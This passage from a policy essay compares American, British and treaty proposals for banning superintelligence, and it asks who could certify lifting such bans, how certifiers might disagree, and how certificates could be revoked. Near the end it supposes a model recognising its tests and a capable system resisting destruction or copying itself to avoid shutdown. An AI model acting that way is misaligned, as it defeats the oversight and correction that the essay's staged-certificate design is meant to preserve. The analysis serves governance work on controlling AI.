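The pause would therefore end once an institution was ready to judge AI systems, whether or not anyone had found them safe. The US pause on virus research ended similarly in 2017. Ending the AI pause this way is reasonable, since the department would still review each system, but it gives the president a great deal of control over the pause. A president who disliked the pause could staff the department within weeks and issue weak rules, while one who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty for years. The Senate could prolong it too, because it would presumably have to confirm the department's head. Wiblin notes that senators can hold up nominees whose views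 on AI are far from their own.

Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes no comparable test for ending the ban on superintelligence. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to pass another law to reverse it. Congress could do that without consulting scientists, or refuse to do it even if scientists and the public had agreed.

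The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their earlier summary covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The press release of 23 September, republished as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the AI to exceed human performance across most domains, which excludes a model that only equals people at many tasks. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

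Neither version specifies which humans the AI has to outperform. Some models already on sale might qualify if the comparison is with an average adult, but far fewer would if it is with the best expert in each field. The department would have to choose the comparison. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a company could lose a very expensive model because of that choice. Somebody therefore has to certify what counts as superintelligence long before anyone assesses whether it is safe.

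Reports differ on what the ban covers. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify their own functions, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Existing models can deceive people, so a ban on every system with that ability would cover much more than superintelligence.

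### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which Alex Sobel presented in the British parliament. The bill has no clause that would lift its ban, review it or make it expire. If the bill became law, Parliament could repeal it by an ordinary vote, without any finding about safety.

The ban covers AI systems that can seriously damage British security because they can neutralize, circumvent or otherwise defeat the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. A system that was far better than any scientist at chemistry and mathematics, but could not resist the authorities, would probably be legal in Britain. The American bill might prohibit it if it also outperformed people in most other domains.

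This definition gives developers a defense that the drafters may not have intended. A company could argue in court that its system can't defeat the authorities and so isn't a superintelligence. The jury would then, in effect, be the certifier. The prosecution would have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, which would also help the company. In the 2023 pause letter, FLI wanted developers to prove safety to that standard. The bill limits the defense by presuming a substantial risk if a company's work has materially improved an AI's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology.

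A company that had learned to control superintelligence would gain little from it in court. It couldn't defend itself by citing the benefits it intended or a voluntary safety code. When deciding whether the company was reckless, a court would consider extra precautions only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence, not to manage one that already existed. These rules are consistent with a permanent ban, but under them the evidence that FLI's condition requires would have no legal use.

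The closest the bill comes to a certificate is the "precautionary assessment". The home secretary would have to prescribe precautions that keep AI systems from getting materially better at the four dangerous skills. Before making these rules, the minister would have to give Parliament an assessment of:

- the threats and how they could arise
- how each precaution reduces the risk
- why the precautions together give "a reasonable degree of assurance"
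- why they restrict no more than necessary

The minister would review the assessment at least every six months. The assessment could lead to looser precautions but couldn't end the ban, because it covers only how to keep AI from acquiring those skills. It would still be a good template for a finding on superintelligence, since a named politician would have to explain why the safeguards are sufficient but not excessive, and later reconsider the question.

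### Could either bill pass?

In September, the American bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that the alliance wanted "a more measured approach".

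The Democrats then won both chambers in November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). Wiblin gives the party at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, its sponsors would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a veto.

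Trump would probably veto the bill because he wants to beat China to the technology. Sanders said he still wants a ban, and that Trump might come around because "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

Wiblin expects that winning over Trump or two thirds of Congress would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack, and guesses that the slogan would then be "ban superintelligence". He wants people to draft good legislation before that happens. An exit clause seems especially worth drafting early, because legislators who had just seen a disaster would be in a hurry to impose a ban and have little interest in how it might end.

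The British government has refused to support Sobel's bill. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, so this one is unlikely to pass soon.

### Auditors and evaluators

If a legislature did want a way to lift the restrictions, it would have to choose a certifier. Private evaluators such as METR have some of the best expertise, but a company decides how much they see. METR read Anthropic's unredacted risk report, while the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worked mostly from published material. Evaluators embedded in a laboratory could see more, including internal tests and arguments among staff. But they might become reluctant to criticize people they worked with every day, and a company that disliked their conclusions could invite someone else next time.

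A law could fix some of this. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft) Section-by-Section Summary* lists definitions for "independent verification organization" and for acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. Legislators could require every developer to pay into a common fund, which a regulator would use to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. Companies would then have no say in who reviewed them, and evaluators wouldn't lose work for reporting problems.

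### Government institutes and regulators

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can employ specialists who don't depend on an AI company for their income. But they test models by agreement with developers and can't forbid a release. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 also created only a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Wiblin thinks that the American center is the likely home of AI regulation and that Congress could fund the center through a bill Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defense bill.

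The British bill would give testers much more power. The home secretary could let a public authority carry out inspections, and the AI Security Institute would be an obvious choice. Inspectors could run a company's model themselves without letting the company watch or keep the test design or detailed results. This would make it harder for the company to train its next model to pass the same test. But the government could publish only general conclusions, so outside scientists couldn't check whether the inspectors had tested the model well.

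Government institutes are also only as independent as their ministers allow. A president who believes his country must win the AI race has a reason to want quick certification. It would help if the institutes had to publish their findings on a fixed date and ministers could not edit them.

A national regulator could test AI systems and also refuse to approve them. Reason (2025) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. The department would also study whether controlled AI systems could reach superintelligence. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the evaluation program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An end date makes sense for a program that may prove useless, but such a law should specify what happens to unapproved systems if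 the program ends.

Choosing the Energy Department also raises an old conflict of interest. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it up in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted, and the Energy Department later took over research and promotion. An agency that wants American AI to succeed shouldn't also decide whether that AI is safe enough.

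### International bodies

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members don't represent their governments. Each year they summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and they are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel could help establish what scientists think, but it has no right to test an unreleased model and can't permit or forbid anything. Governments can also ignore it. In September, Trump repeated to the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

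Only a treaty body could have legal power over developers in many countries. In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed a letter in favor of one. The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

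The treaty's upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the American bill. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Training a similar model would violate the treaty but would not trigger the American pause. The researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods let developers build more capable systems with the same amount.

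Their estimates also show why a national certifier isn't enough. If the United States stopped alone, they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds. It would presumably also decide when to end the halt, which is supposed to last until AI can advance without catastrophic risks. The plan keeps the council small so that it can act quickly. But if both governments wanted superintelligence, they could approve it over everyone else's objections, and the plan gives the public no vote.

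| Candidate | Expertise | Access to unreleased models | Independence | Power to refuse | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors and embedded evaluators | High | Whatever the company allows | Weak if the company chooses or pays them | None | Companies that invite them |
| UK and US government institutes | High | By agreement | From companies, less so from ministers | None | Companies that cooperate |
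| National regulator | Would have to hire it | By law | Depends on who appoints its leaders | Yes | One country |
| UN scientific panel | Broad | None | Fairly good | None | Readers in every country |
| Treaty body | Would have to hire it | By inspection | Depends on the leading governments | Yes | All members |

### Why divide the work?

No candidate in the table is strong in every column, which is a practical reason to use several. The principled reason is that scientists can estimate the chance that a system will escape control, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. Legislators, who can't estimate the danger well, do have that authority. Since every citizen would bear the risk, there is also a good case for asking them directly, as FLI's requirement of public buy-in suggests.

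A sensible division would have scientists report the facts, an elected body decide whether to accept the risk, and the public give or refuse consent. This fits the finding that many Americans want scientific organizations and regulators involved in the decision. Each group would answer a question suited to it, and everyone could see which group had said no. Whaling nations, for example, could complain that politics had overruled science because the scientists had already published a method for setting catch limits.

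In March 2026, Sanders introduced a separate bill that would leave the decision to resume entirely to Congress. It would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill's findings include warnings from Elon Musk and Dario Amodei. The bill would not require anyone to test whether the law worked before construction resumed.

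Dividing the work also makes it more likely that safe systems will be rejected. Suppose each of three bodies has an 80% chance of approving a safe system. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three approve is only 51%, so nearly half of all safe systems would be rejected. Supporters would reply that requiring three approvals also stops dangerous systems. If each body has a 10% chance of wrongly approving one, all three would do so only once in 1,000 cases, again assuming independence.

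That reply works only if each body judges independently, but legislators and voters would rely heavily on the scientists. If each of those two groups accepted a mistaken scientific finding 90% of the time, all three bodies would approve a dangerous system in about 8% of cases, 81 times as often as if they judged independently. Three approvals might then be little better than one, and each group could feel less responsible because it expected the others to catch mistakes. So the scientific stage needs the most protection from pressure, and it should include at least two teams that work separately.

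### From application to decision

Suppose a group of countries adopts FLI's prohibition by treaty but allows exceptions for one named project at a time. Before anyone applies for an exception, each legislature sets a maximum acceptable risk, and the treaty body fixes the rules for measuring scientific consensus and public support. A company then applies to train a system that might turn out to be superintelligent. The times in the table are invented but not exaggerated.

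| Step | Who acts | Months | How it could stall | How somebody could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the company's plans and safety case | National regulator | 1 | Endless requests for more documents | Officials hope for jobs at the company |
| Test earlier models and the company's controls | Government institute and outside evaluators | 6 | Too few testers, or the company delays access | The company picks friendly evaluators |
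| Estimate the risk and survey the field | Scientific panel | 4 | Members can't agree on the wording | Industry funds many of the scientists |
| Decide whether to accept the risk | National legislature | 3 | Leaders never schedule a vote | Campaign donations |
| Consent to the project | Voters | 4 | Lawsuits over the question | Advertising, or persuasion by AI |
| Inspect the site and approve | Treaty body | 2 | A government uses its veto to bargain | Leading powers trade approvals |

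The whole sequence takes 20 months if nothing goes wrong. That would be very slow for an ordinary product, but shorter than the 38 months the US government spent on a policy for virus research. The bigger danger is that someone who opposes the project stalls it by failing to act. For instance, the regulator could keep declaring the application incomplete.

If a body misses its deadline for deciding on an application, the project should stay on hold. Automatic approval would be reckless here, because a company could win by overwhelming a small testing team with paperwork. After a missed deadline, the company could ask a court to order a decision, but the court couldn't order an approval. Legislators who didn't want to vote could still delay, but they would have to do so in public.

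The company shouldn't be able to change the project along the way. If it doubled the planned computation after the scientists had reported, their finding would no longer apply, and the testers and scientists would have to review the project again. A rich company could afford to wait 20 months, but a university or a small rival might not be able to, and in that case Dean Ball's fear of a licensed monopoly would be partly justified. The treaty countries could pay for smaller applicants' testing, but they couldn't easily pay for a huge data center standing idle during the review.

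A company that passed would get a certificate for one system, with a limit on computation, a list of permitted uses and an expiry date, rather than general permission to build superintelligence. The halts on recombinant DNA and virus research ended in a similar way.

### When two certifiers disagree

Suppose the legislature has set the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. One testing team puts the risk at one in a million, and the other puts it at 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average of these estimates is about 1 in 2,000, so the project fails. But many forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. It is about 1 in 32,000, so the project passes. An official who could choose the method after seeing the estimates could therefore decide whether the project passes.

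It would be better to find out why the teams disagree before averaging their estimates. If one team has found a way for the model to escape, the other should try to reproduce it. This might take only a few days, and they would probably agree afterward. If they judged the same evidence differently, the panel should publish both estimates, and the project should wait unless both are below the limit. This rule lets one overcautious team block a safe project, so a third team should review any disagreement that lasts more than a few months. Two of the three teams could then decide, and any dissenting team's reasons would go to the legislature.

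The opposite rule, requiring only one approval, would be much worse. If five certifiers each had a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, a company that applied to all of them would have a 41% chance of getting at least one approval. Certifiers that depended on fees would also have a reason to become more lenient, and so would governments that wanted to attract AI companies. A treaty should therefore require each member to refuse systems that another member's regulator has rejected, at least until the treaty body has heard the case.

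Disagreements between scientists and voters are easier to settle, because under FLI's wording a project needs the approval of both.

### How to revoke a certificate

New evidence could undermine a certificate at any time. Testers might learn that the model had recognized their tests, or an employee might reveal that the company had hidden a failure. Any one certifier should then be able to suspend the project immediately, rather than wait another 20 months for everyone to reconsider. Restarting it should require the agreement of every certifier whose findings the new evidence affects.

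The British bill would create useful powers for this. The home secretary could order a company to stop an activity if an AI's dangerous skills had reached, or were approaching, a level that threatened national security. The company needn't have broken any rule, which matters because a model can acquire a dangerous skill without anyone being at fault. An order could last up to six months. To renew it, the home secretary would have to review the evidence and give Parliament reasons, so a wrongly suspended company would get regular chances to resume.

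A company that had spent billions of dollars on a training run would have good reason to sue over a suspension, and officials who feared a large award of damages might hesitate to order one. Legislators could reduce both problems by stating in the certificate that a suspension made in good faith carries no right to compensation. Investors would then price in the risk before the company started the run.

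The certifiers must also be able to enforce their decision. During training this is fairly easy, because inspectors can have the chips switched off. After release it may be impossible if copies of the model are on computers around the world. The US bill would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a capable system might resist that or copy itself beforehand. Certificates should therefore come in stages. The company would first get permission to train the system in an isolated facility, then to use it there for limited purposes, and only much later to connect it to the outside world. Before the company could move to the next stage, inspectors would have to show that they could still shut the system down.
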